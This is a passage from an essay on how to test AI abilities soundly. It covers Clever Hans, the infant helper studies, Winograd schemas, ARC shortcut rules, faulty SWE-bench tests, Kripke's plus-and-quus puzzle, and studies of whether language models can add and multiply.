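| Condition | If Hans could calculate | If Hans was reading the questioner's face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer away | Right | Right | Right |
| Questioner doesn't know the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
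| Hans can't see the questioner's face | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The first row shows why the earlier check failed. The check ruled out signals from the trainer, but it couldn't distinguish a horse that could calculate from one that could read any questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans watched for tiny changes of expression and stopped tapping when he saw them. The questioners made these signals unintentionally, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

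A modern case went through more rounds. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues published a study of whether babies as young as six months prefer helpful characters. The babies watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one episode a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the triangle or the square, almost all reached for the helper. Hamlin's team had considered other explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and found no clear preference in control experiments for these.

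In 2012, D. Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top, which these controls had not addressed. Perhaps the babies just liked the bouncing. Scarf's team ran the show in three versions, with the circle bouncing only after it was helped, only after it was hindered, or both times. The babies preferred whichever character appeared in the episode with the bouncing, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both.

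Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments indicating that small differences in Scarf's version might have kept the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to get anywhere. In 2024, a third group repeated the original study with many more babies in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. But it doesn't prove that babies can't tell helping from hindering, since reaching for a puppet is only one way they might show it.

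Scarf's team went beyond pointing out the bounce and ran a version with bouncing only in the hindering episode. The two explanations predicted different choices in this version. Babies who like helpers should still choose the helper, while babies who like bouncing should choose the hinderer. Without this test, readers would have had no way to choose between the explanations. Hamlin also answered with experiments, so each side had the other's results to examine.

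### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks that AI researchers should work more like this. She set out six principles in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and Mitchell's article on them appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2026. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and build controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
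3. Vary the questions in new ways, to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Consider the difference between performance and competence.
6. Analyse the kinds of errors it makes, and welcome negative results.

She calls the second principle perhaps the most important and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. She illustrates the first with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling, though the monkey's expression signals terror. Millière and Rathkopf would add the opposite warning, that researchers can dismiss a process merely because it isn't human.

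The sixth principle goes against the field's incentives. Reviewers at AI conferences often reject replications as "incremental", according to Mitchell, and people who publish deflating explanations get called AI deniers. The principle is also hard to follow because developers replace models long before anyone could finish a debate like the one over the climbing circle, which took seventeen years.

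### Winograd schemas

In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a more objective test than Turing's. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, each followed by a question. An example from Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* is "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", followed by "What was full?" If "empty" replaces "full", the answer changes from the cup to the bottle. It seems one has to know how pouring works to get both right. The designers wrote a few hundred schemas they believed were "Google-proof", meaning a machine couldn't find the answers with a web search or anything like it.

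The best program in a 2016 competition scored 58%, when guessing would score about 50%. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on one set of schemas, and other models soon reached about 97%, roughly the human level. By then researchers had noticed that many schemas allowed a shortcut. For example, one sentence reads "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster." A model trained on text where "sports car" often appears near "fast" can pick the sports car without working out who passed whom.

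Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to repair the test. Their WinoGrande (2019) contains 44,000 sentences, mostly free of easy shortcuts because the researchers ran a simple AI method on each sentence and threw out those it solved too easily. Models did much worse at first, but within two years the best were close to 90%, against 94% for people. The filter was also applied to single sentences rather than pairs, so some sentences were kept without the other half of their pair. A later study used only complete pairs and required a model to get both sentences right, and models were much less accurate than people.

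Scoring by pairs catches a model that ignores the changed word, because it gives the same answer twice and gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. It wouldn't catch a model that links sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness, because that model gets both "faster" and "slower" right. To catch this shortcut, a designer could swap the vehicles: "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster." The answer is now the mail truck, but the association still favours the sports car.

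The models' success on the schemas didn't settle whether they had common sense, because it had another plausible explanation. Finding that explanation didn't settle the question either.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

Mitchell's own group has studied a similar problem in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, from 2023, is a simpler version with 480 tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev's *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) justifies this design by arguing that a high score over many variations of a concept indicates a robust understanding of it. At the time, people scored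 91% and GPT-4 scored 25%.

Later models caught up, and *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tasks as text, with a number for each colour. With medium reasoning effort and programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged whether it was the one the designers intended.

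In one task the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This produced the right grid only because of which numbers happened to stand for the colours. When the models got a grid right, they stated the intended rule 72% to 80% of the time, which Mitchell rounds to about 70%. For people the figure was about 90%.

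The human figure is less certain than it looks because it leaves out the 19% of people's rules that the team couldn't classify, which were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 74%, the same as the models'. That is unlikely, but only a new study of people could rule it out. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts. They reply that others had used scores from this same number format to claim humanlike abstraction, and that they dispute that inference.

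A control replaced the number codes with arbitrary symbols, which should lower models' scores if they exploit the numbers. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that the codes contributed to the original scores, although most of the performance on ARC remained. The control may also be flawed, since rows of unfamiliar symbols could be harder for a model to read as a grid.

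Judging by accuracy alone would overestimate the models on text but underestimate them on pictures. When given pictures, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced the right grid for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could identify a rule and still fail to apply it.

The implications of these results for construct validity depend on the claim. A model that finds an odd rule that fits every example has done some reasoning, and the researchers don't call such rules incorrect. The unintended rules are stronger evidence against the claim that models reason with humanlike concepts, the ability Chollet built ARC to measure, than against the claim that models can find patterns in new data.

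*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) widens the test by checking each rule in five ways, because a person who has grasped a rule can usually do more with it than produce one output. The model must write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. On 400 ARC tasks, five models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary outputs right but passed all five checks on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five checks nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

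Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that independently passes each of five checks 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. For a fairer comparison, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Five different checks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a single check. When one of the five checks is left out, the rates are almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Using different checks may therefore reveal only slightly more failures than repeating the same one.

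On 50 new tasks, the models passed all five checks between 1% and 8% of the time. These low scores are hard to interpret because the researchers mostly used low reasoning effort and didn't test people on the same checks for comparison.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A faulty test can also understate what a model can do. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks for a fix. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three independently judging each one, and in 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

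In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised people to stop using the benchmark, partly because of growing contamination. It had re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

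OpenAI picked 138 problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it still means that 82 problems are flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500. Contamination makes the scores even harder to interpret. A model that has seen the official fix during training could pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions, while a model that is better at programming but hasn't seen the fix would fail.

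The audit took at least 828 individual reviews, but proving a test faulty is still easier than writing a sound one. A reviewer needs to find only one correct solution that the test rejects, while the designer has to allow for every correct solution. Three experts per problem had not managed to confirm that the tests did this. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws as well.

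### How much a flaw should count

A hypothetical example shows what a critic can achieve. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. The model passes a test that 95% of models with the ability would pass and only 10% of models without it. A critic then proposes a shortcut that, if it works, would let 95% of models without the ability pass too.

| State of the criticism | Models without the ability that would pass | Probability of the ability, given the pass |
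|---|---|---|
| No criticism yet | 10% | 0.90 |
| The shortcut has a 10% chance of working | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5% | 0.84 |
| A control shows that it works | 95% | 0.50 |

A possible flaw in a test should lower confidence in a pass a little, and a more plausible flaw should lower it more. If a control shows that the flaw produces the result, the pass should no longer count as evidence that the model has the ability. It isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability either, so the probability that the model has it returns to the 50% where it started.

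To push the probability that a model has an ability below 50%, a critic needs the model to fail a test it would have passed with that ability. Pfungst had such a result, because a horse that could calculate wouldn't need to see anyone's face. Pointing out the sports car shortcut in the early Winograd schemas didn't provide one. Sugawara and Tsugita make the same point about conversation tests, that a machine might understand language and still fail to pass for a person. A critic who claims that an ability is absent therefore has to build a test too.

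### Moving the goalposts

Chen, Belkin and colleagues accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts after each new success. Sceptics could face the same charge over the Winograd test. When the best program scored 58%, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that a machine that couldn't tell what "it" referred to was unlikely to take over the world. Anyone who thought less of AI because of that score should surely have thought more of it when a program scored 97%.

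It was some reason, but perhaps not as much as this suggests. A test with shortcuts is too easy to pass, so failing it can be more informative than passing it. A real flaw also doesn't depend on the score. The bouncing circle was a flaw in the 2007 study whatever the babies chose, and the sports car shortcut was there when programs scored 58%. By contrast, the argument that a test can't have measured reasoning because a machine passed it relies only on the score. Fodor's examples of chess and Go justify some general caution about new benchmarks. But they apply to every task a machine might master, so a sceptic who relies on them alone will never have to accept a result.

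The remedy is for both sides to agree in advance what each result would show. Suppose that they want to know whether a model solves sentences like the one about the sports car by association. They write several hundred new ones, half with the vehicles in their expected roles and half with the roles swapped, and check that people find both kinds easy. Then they sign something like this, with thresholds invented for the example:

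| Expected roles | Swapped roles | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% right | At least 90% right | Association doesn't explain the success, and the critic drops that objection |
| At least 90% right | At most 60% right | The success depended on association, and the proponent withdraws it as evidence of common sense |
| At most 60% right | At most 60% right | There is no success to explain, and both sides check the prompt and answer format before saying anything about ability |
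| Any other combination | Any other combination | Both sides publish the scores and claim neither conclusion |

Such an agreement can't cover flaws that nobody has noticed. If Hamlin's team had signed one in 2007, their test would still have included the bounce. Critics should therefore be free to raise a new objection after the results are in, but it counts only as a possible flaw until they test it with a control.

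### A procedure for designing a test

The steps below apply whether the designer hopes to find that a model has an ability or that it lacks one. Changing the numbers in arithmetic problems is an example of a control from the third step.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| State the claim with its task range, conditions and success rate | Two readers disagree about whether a given score would support it |
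| List the ways to pass without the ability and the ways to fail with it, and ask a critic to add more | The critic quickly names a plausible one that wasn't on the list |
| Build a control for each item on the list | The ability and the rival explanation predict the same score on the control |
| Give the test to competent people and have others check the scoring | Experts fail easy questions, or the scoring rejects correct answers |
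| Agree with the critic on what each result would show | Someone's interpretation of a score changes once the score is known |
| Run the test on new questions, then read a sample of right and wrong answers | Right answers rest on accidents of the questions, or wrong ones on the format |
| Compare the scores with those on other tests of the same ability | The models change places from one test to the next |

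## Inferring a general ability from limited examples: the case of arithmetic

Teachers test whether a seven-year-old can add by setting a few dozen sums. If the child gets nearly all of them right, the teacher concludes that the child can add, and nobody objects that the test covered only a tiny share of all possible sums. Language models have answered far more sums than any child, yet people still dispute whether they can add. Arithmetic is a good case for studying this dispute because everyone agrees on the right answers, which leaves the question of how much correct answers can show about a general ability.

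The teacher relies on more than the score. She chose sums that need carrying, she can check the child's working, and she doubts that the child has memorised the answers. She also knows that most children who pass such a test keep adding correctly in later life. She would have less evidence about a model. Its training data may have included the test sums, and nobody has tracked the later performance of thousands of similar models.

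Even a child's arithmetic score can be hard to interpret on its own. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a university teacher of the philosophy of AI, points out that a nine-year-old passes in multiplication if she can multiply two four-digit numbers. OpenAI's o1-mini can do that too, but in an experiment by Yuntian Deng it got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. The essayist finds it hard to say that such a model knows how to multiply. However, nobody gives a nine-year-old that test, and he sees no guarantee that she would do better.

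### How much of the range a test covers

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs to add. A test of 2,000 sums covers about 0.25% of them, but how the tester picked the sums matters more than the share they cover. If she drew them at random, the accuracy on her 2,000 will be close to the accuracy on all 810,000, just as a poll of 2,000 voters can estimate the vote of a whole country. A system that was wrong on 1% of the pairs would answer 2,000 random sums without a mistake in only about two of every billion tests.

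A random sample often misses rare exceptions. A system that was wrong on exactly one pair would pass the same test 99.75% of the time. The sample also gives no estimate of accuracy on four-digit sums, because it contains none.

Random sums also include few of the hardest cases. In 457 + 348, the ones column produces a carry, so the tens column becomes 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and produces another. Only about 4.5% of three-digit sums have a tens column that carries only because of the carry from the ones column. A child who did 40 random sums would meet about two of these, so a sensible teacher adds more.

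Some researchers do the same for models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 128 sums at each of three lengths. Half are random, and the rest are divided into four groups of 16: sums with no carry, sums with one isolated carry, sums in which a carry runs through every digit, and sums whose digits suggest carrying but which have no long chain of carries. A model that carries too readily would fail the last group, and a random test might include few sums of that kind.

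### Plus and quus

However well the tester chooses, her record of answers is finite, and addition isn't. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a famous puzzle out of this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic says that, to be consistent with your past use of the word "plus", you should have answered 5. Perhaps, he says, you always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

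x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus just as well as it fits addition. Replying that you were counting two heaps together doesn't help, because the sceptic will suggest that by "count" you meant something that agrees with counting except for heaps of 57 or more.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work Kripke was interpreting, had noticed the same problem with number series. The essay on rule-following gives the example of a child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111. She isn't wrong if her rule was to list the solutions of

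(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that a finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. For sums of two three-digit numbers, we can count the hypotheses. The sums range from 200 to 1,998, so there are 1,799 possible values. After 2,000 correct answers to different sums, 808,000 pairs remain untried. If the answer to each of those could be any of the 1,799 values, then 1,799^808,000 functions fit the record, a number with about 2.6 million digits, and only one of them is addition.

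So no record of answers proves that a person or a model follows the rule. Kripke's sceptic also argues that no fact, even one about your own mind, makes it true that you meant addition, but we don't need to settle that here. The limit on what answers can prove applies to children and models alike, so it can't be a reason to credit one and doubt the other.

### Why some rivals deserve more attention than others

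Addition and quus both predict every answer on record, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. There may be other reasons to prefer one, so the argument does not show that quus is as credible as addition.

The usual reason for inferring addition rather than quus is simplicity. Kripke's definition of quus needs addition, a cutoff, and an arbitrary answer for everything above the cutoff. But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary, a difficulty the philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised for this kind of reply in the 1950s. Someone whose language had a basic word for quus would need an extra clause to define addition.

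This difficulty is less serious when we ask how a physical system came to behave as it does. To produce the odd answers above the cutoff, a programmer would have to write an extra instruction, and a model would have to learn one, presumably from text in which large sums came to 5. There is almost no such text, so we can dismiss quus as a hypothesis about models.

Some cutoffs are harder to dismiss. People write short sums far more often than long ones, so a model gets a lot of practice in training with sums like 47 + 25 and little with sums of two 40-digit numbers. This lack of practice can make a model add well up to some length and badly beyond it, without any special instruction to fail. Simplicity is therefore a good argument against an arbitrary exception in the middle of a well-practised range, but a poor one against a limit at its edge.

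Kripke also discussed how mistakes complicate the problem. People who can add sometimes get sums wrong, so we can't identify their rule just by listing what they would answer. A model that gets 80% of three-digit sums right might be adding and making slips, or it might be following another procedure that agrees with addition 80% of the time. The best way to choose between these explanations is to look at which sums it gets wrong and how.

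### What GPT-3's sums showed

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes one of the first serious attempts to find out whether a language model had memorised the answers to sums. It reports the model's accuracy on 2,000 random sums of each length, after a few examples in the prompt. The last column below gives the scores we would expect if GPT-3 had followed one procedure with the same chance of error at every digit. We set that chance to match its three-digit score.

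| Digits (up to) | Possible ordered pairs | GPT-3's accuracy | Expected with a constant chance of error per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 1 million | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 100 million | 25.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 9–10% | 69% |

The developers searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit problems it was tested on, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,604 of the additions right, so at least 1,587 of its correct answers were to problems the search hadn't found. The developers also noticed that many of its mistakes looked like a failure to carry a 1.

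Both findings count against a lookup table of whole sums. If the table came from sums written in those two forms, it would have covered less than 1% of the test. It would also be unlikely to produce answers that are right except for a missing carry, an error that a system adding column by column could easily make. GPT-3 did not simply ignore carrying either, since a system that added each column and never carried would get only about 30% of these sums right.

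The evidence still falls well short of showing that the model learned the full rule. A sum could have been in the training data in a form the search didn't cover, such as numbers written in a column or the same two numbers in reverse order. The search also covered only three-digit sums. There are only 10,000 sums of numbers up to two digits, few enough to memorise, so the perfect score on those is the least informative result in the table.

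The fall in accuracy on longer sums is a bigger problem. Someone who has learned to carry can apply the same steps to a fourth column, and occasional slips would have reduced the score from 80% on three-digit sums to about 75% on four-digit sums. GPT-3's score fell to 25.5%, so whatever procedure it had learned didn't extend reliably beyond three digits. Examples in the prompt also made a large difference. On four-digit sums, GPT-3 got 4% right with no examples, 14% with one, and 25.5% with several.

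*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports an apparent case of recall. GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, but gave the same answer when the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, although the correct answer was now 21111110. They guessed that the model had seen the first sum many times on the internet. This is only one example, but it shows why testers should avoid memorable numbers. A model can also recall some answers and calculate others, so one recalled answer doesn't establish how it got the rest.

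### Changing the names and numbers in word problems

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, but they can change the questions and see whether the score drops. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, did this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They started with GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that was already public when developers trained the models. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the old ones, and they tested 25 models.

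They also made harder versions. One added two clauses that changed the calculation. Another added a clause that should make no difference. In one such problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
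|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The results with new names and numbers only modestly support this. GPT-4o's score barely fell. Gemma2-9b-it's score fell by eight points, perhaps because contamination had inflated its original score, but it still got 79% of the new questions right and can't have memorised those answers. It might have memorised the method for each type of question, but applying a familiar method to new numbers is much of what schools teach.

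Even the modest drops may partly be chance. Mistral-7b-v0.1 fell from 48% to 41.1%, but a score of 48% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) objects on similar grounds that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact, when it was itself a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that several of their results would not be statistically significant on the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a question will get every version of it right, so any variation between versions is a sign of incomplete understanding.

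That is a strict standard, and they admit that people don't quite meet it. They believe people vary very little on such easy questions, especially with paper to write on. This is plausible, but they compared the models with an imagined student rather than real ones.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models using a method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range didn't increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

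The remaining failures had several apparent causes. The drop disappeared for phi-2, a small model, when it could write a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic rather than reasoning. Gemma-2b improved when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also points out that a score on word problems depends on reading, planning and calculation, so a lower score alone doesn't show which one failed.

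A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there was no drop. With only 100 original questions, the retest could have missed a small one. Długosz and colleagues weakened the evidence for a general failure, but they didn't show that the models reason well.

The effect of irrelevant clauses is harder to explain away, since even o1-preview's accuracy fell to 77.4%. But some of these questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a pupil might reasonably suppose the teacher mentioned the donation for a reason. Some of the wrong answers, however, are clear mistakes. When o1-preview was given today's prices and told that prices were 10% lower last year, it took 10% off a bill due now.

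The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still commonly cite the 2024 study. Its scores describe models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show the limits of models in 2026. Its method has lasted better, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. That paper records how fragile performance is on each template as well as the average score. The average alone can't show whether a model has mastered some methods and not others.

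### From short sums to long ones

To find out whether a model can do sums only at the lengths it learned from, a tester has to use longer numbers, because new numbers of the same length can't reveal that limit. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) trained small models on 1,000 sums with numbers of one to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 30 digits. It gave GPT-3 four examples in the prompt instead of training it. Spelling out the steps in finer detail improved GPT-3's accuracy both on numbers as long as those in the examples and on longer ones.

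A failure on longer sums can have causes that have little to do with addition. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates some of them. The researchers trained small models on two-digit sums and then changed one thing at a time:

- the same small numbers, written in a three-digit layout;
- three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320;
- sums with a carry into the hundreds, such as 289 + 173;
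- sums that produce a new thousands digit, such as 782 + 289.

If a model already fails when only the layout changes, the tester can't blame carrying.

The order of writing also makes addition harder for a model than for a child. A child writes the ones digit first, but a model that answers immediately has to start with the leftmost digit, which can depend on a carry from the other end of the sum. For example, 4999 + 5000 begins with a 9, but 4999 + 5001 begins with a 1. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) explains that a model writing in this order must learn a more complicated procedure that takes the whole sum into account.

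In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that models' declining accuracy on longer problems shows that they never learn the rule. His example is MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew, while a pocket calculator would have scored 100% throughout. Marcus concludes that the model succeeds on problems that resemble its training examples and has no general procedure.

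MathGLM is not a reliable calculator, but its lower accuracy on longer problems doesn't alone show that it hasn't learned a rule. A person who follows the rule and sometimes slips will also do worse on longer problems. If each difficult step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, 99% of answers with one such step will be right, but only about 82% of answers with 20. We therefore have to look at how accuracy declines and where the mistakes occur. Independent slips should produce a gradual fall, with the mistakes at the difficult steps. If the model relies on similarity to its training examples, it should do better on familiar numbers than on unfamiliar ones of the same length.

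In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in some of the leading models of 2025. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models got a noticeable share of the sums wrong even at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it could run code, but it still made mistakes when it miscopied the result or didn't use the code.

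Most mistakes were of two kinds. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers sideways into the wrong columns. Together these accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

The close carry errors look like slips. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and compared where the first error occurred with where it would occur if the slips were independent. The match was often close, though several models did better than expected on the last carry. This is some evidence that the models carry out something like column addition and fail at random on its hardest step.

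The misalignment errors fit that account less well. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, probably because its software cuts numbers into groups of three digits and leaves a shorter group otherwise. Someone adding column by column would not find 60 digits easier than 59. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies instead of a reliable procedure, and they mention that researchers looking inside other models found several flawed mechanisms that together make the right answer more likely.

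These results are for answers without written working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares the same models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The researchers counted an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% |
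| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% |

GPT-5 went from failing most multiplications to getting nearly all of them right with no further training. Any claim that it can or can't multiply should therefore state the amount of working involved. The two studies used different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and newer models may do better on both sets.

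### Observations that raise confidence in a rule

Each kind of test counts against a particular rival to the rule, so a tester learns most by combining them.

| Observation | Rival it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on untried sums of the usual length | A stored list of sums | A procedure that works only at that length |
| Right answers on sums longer than any in training | A limit at the edge of the practised range | A limit further out |
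| Right answers when the notation changes | Associations with familiar strings of digits | A method that converts the new notation and then uses a shortcut |
| Mistakes at the difficult steps, and few elsewhere | Recall, and guesses from the overall look of the sum | A partial method that often breaks down |

A tester cannot easily be sure that a sum is longer than any in the training data unless she trained the model herself or can search that data. With a commercial model, she can only choose numbers that are longer than those people usually add and unlikely to have appeared anywhere. She can do this easily with random 40-digit numbers, because there are about 10^80 possible pairs and almost all of them are new.

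A tester could also change the notation by replacing the digits 0 to 9 with the letters A to J and explaining the code in the prompt. Then 27 + 15 = 42 becomes CH + BF = EC. A system that adds by rule can still use the rule, while one that depends on having seen "27 + 15" can't. *A2RBench* (2026) does something similar with abstract puzzles. It subtracts a model's accuracy with changed symbols from its accuracy with the original ones, and treats the difference as a sign of an "illusion of understanding". That name assumes too much, because the new symbols may simply be harder to read, as with the symbol version of ARC. A moderate drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, though success in the new notation is good evidence that it has one.

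The working behind a wrong answer can show what a model is able to do. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, a 2023 post on a statistics blog, a contributor named Bob used worked examples to teach GPT-4 to multiply by splitting numbers into hundreds, tens and ones. It then correctly multiplied 423 by 567, and 2,357 by 15, a combination of lengths he hadn't demonstrated. With two four-digit numbers, it split them correctly and worked out the 16 partial products, but it couldn't add them all up. Most of the method had carried over, though an examiner who saw only the wrong total would conclude that it hadn't. Bob had meant to say in his title that GPT-4 couldn't do four-digit multiplication, but he realised he had shown only that his prompt didn't work.

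Other mistakes suggest a shortcut. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models did worst on the middle digits of an answer, and takes this as a sign of superficial pattern-matching. The reasoning is that the first and last digits of a product are easy to guess. Any product of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 3 ends in 1, and the rough size of the two numbers often gives the first digit, but the middle digits depend on all the digits of both numbers. However, a person doing long multiplication also has the most figures to add up in the middle, so a careful worker who sometimes slips would often go wrong there too. To tell guesses from slips, a tester would look at the written working or check whether a single missed carry explains the wrong digits.

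None of these observations rules out quus, since a model could pass every test in the table and still answer 5 to some sum nobody has tried. But by then the tester would have good evidence against each rival explanation that has a known cause. She could reasonably say that the model can add over the range she tested and somewhat beyond, with less confidence as the numbers grow. Similarly, few of us would trust anyone, however good at arithmetic, to add two 100-digit numbers in their head.

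### Where the analogy with understanding breaks down

People often use arithmetic to argue about whether AI models understand. Some say that we credit a child with addition after a few dozen sums, so we should credit a model with understanding after thousands of good answers. Others say that a model that can't extend addition to longer numbers has only imitated it, and that its apparent understanding of other things is imitation too. Both arguments assume that what we learn about addition also applies to other kinds of understanding.

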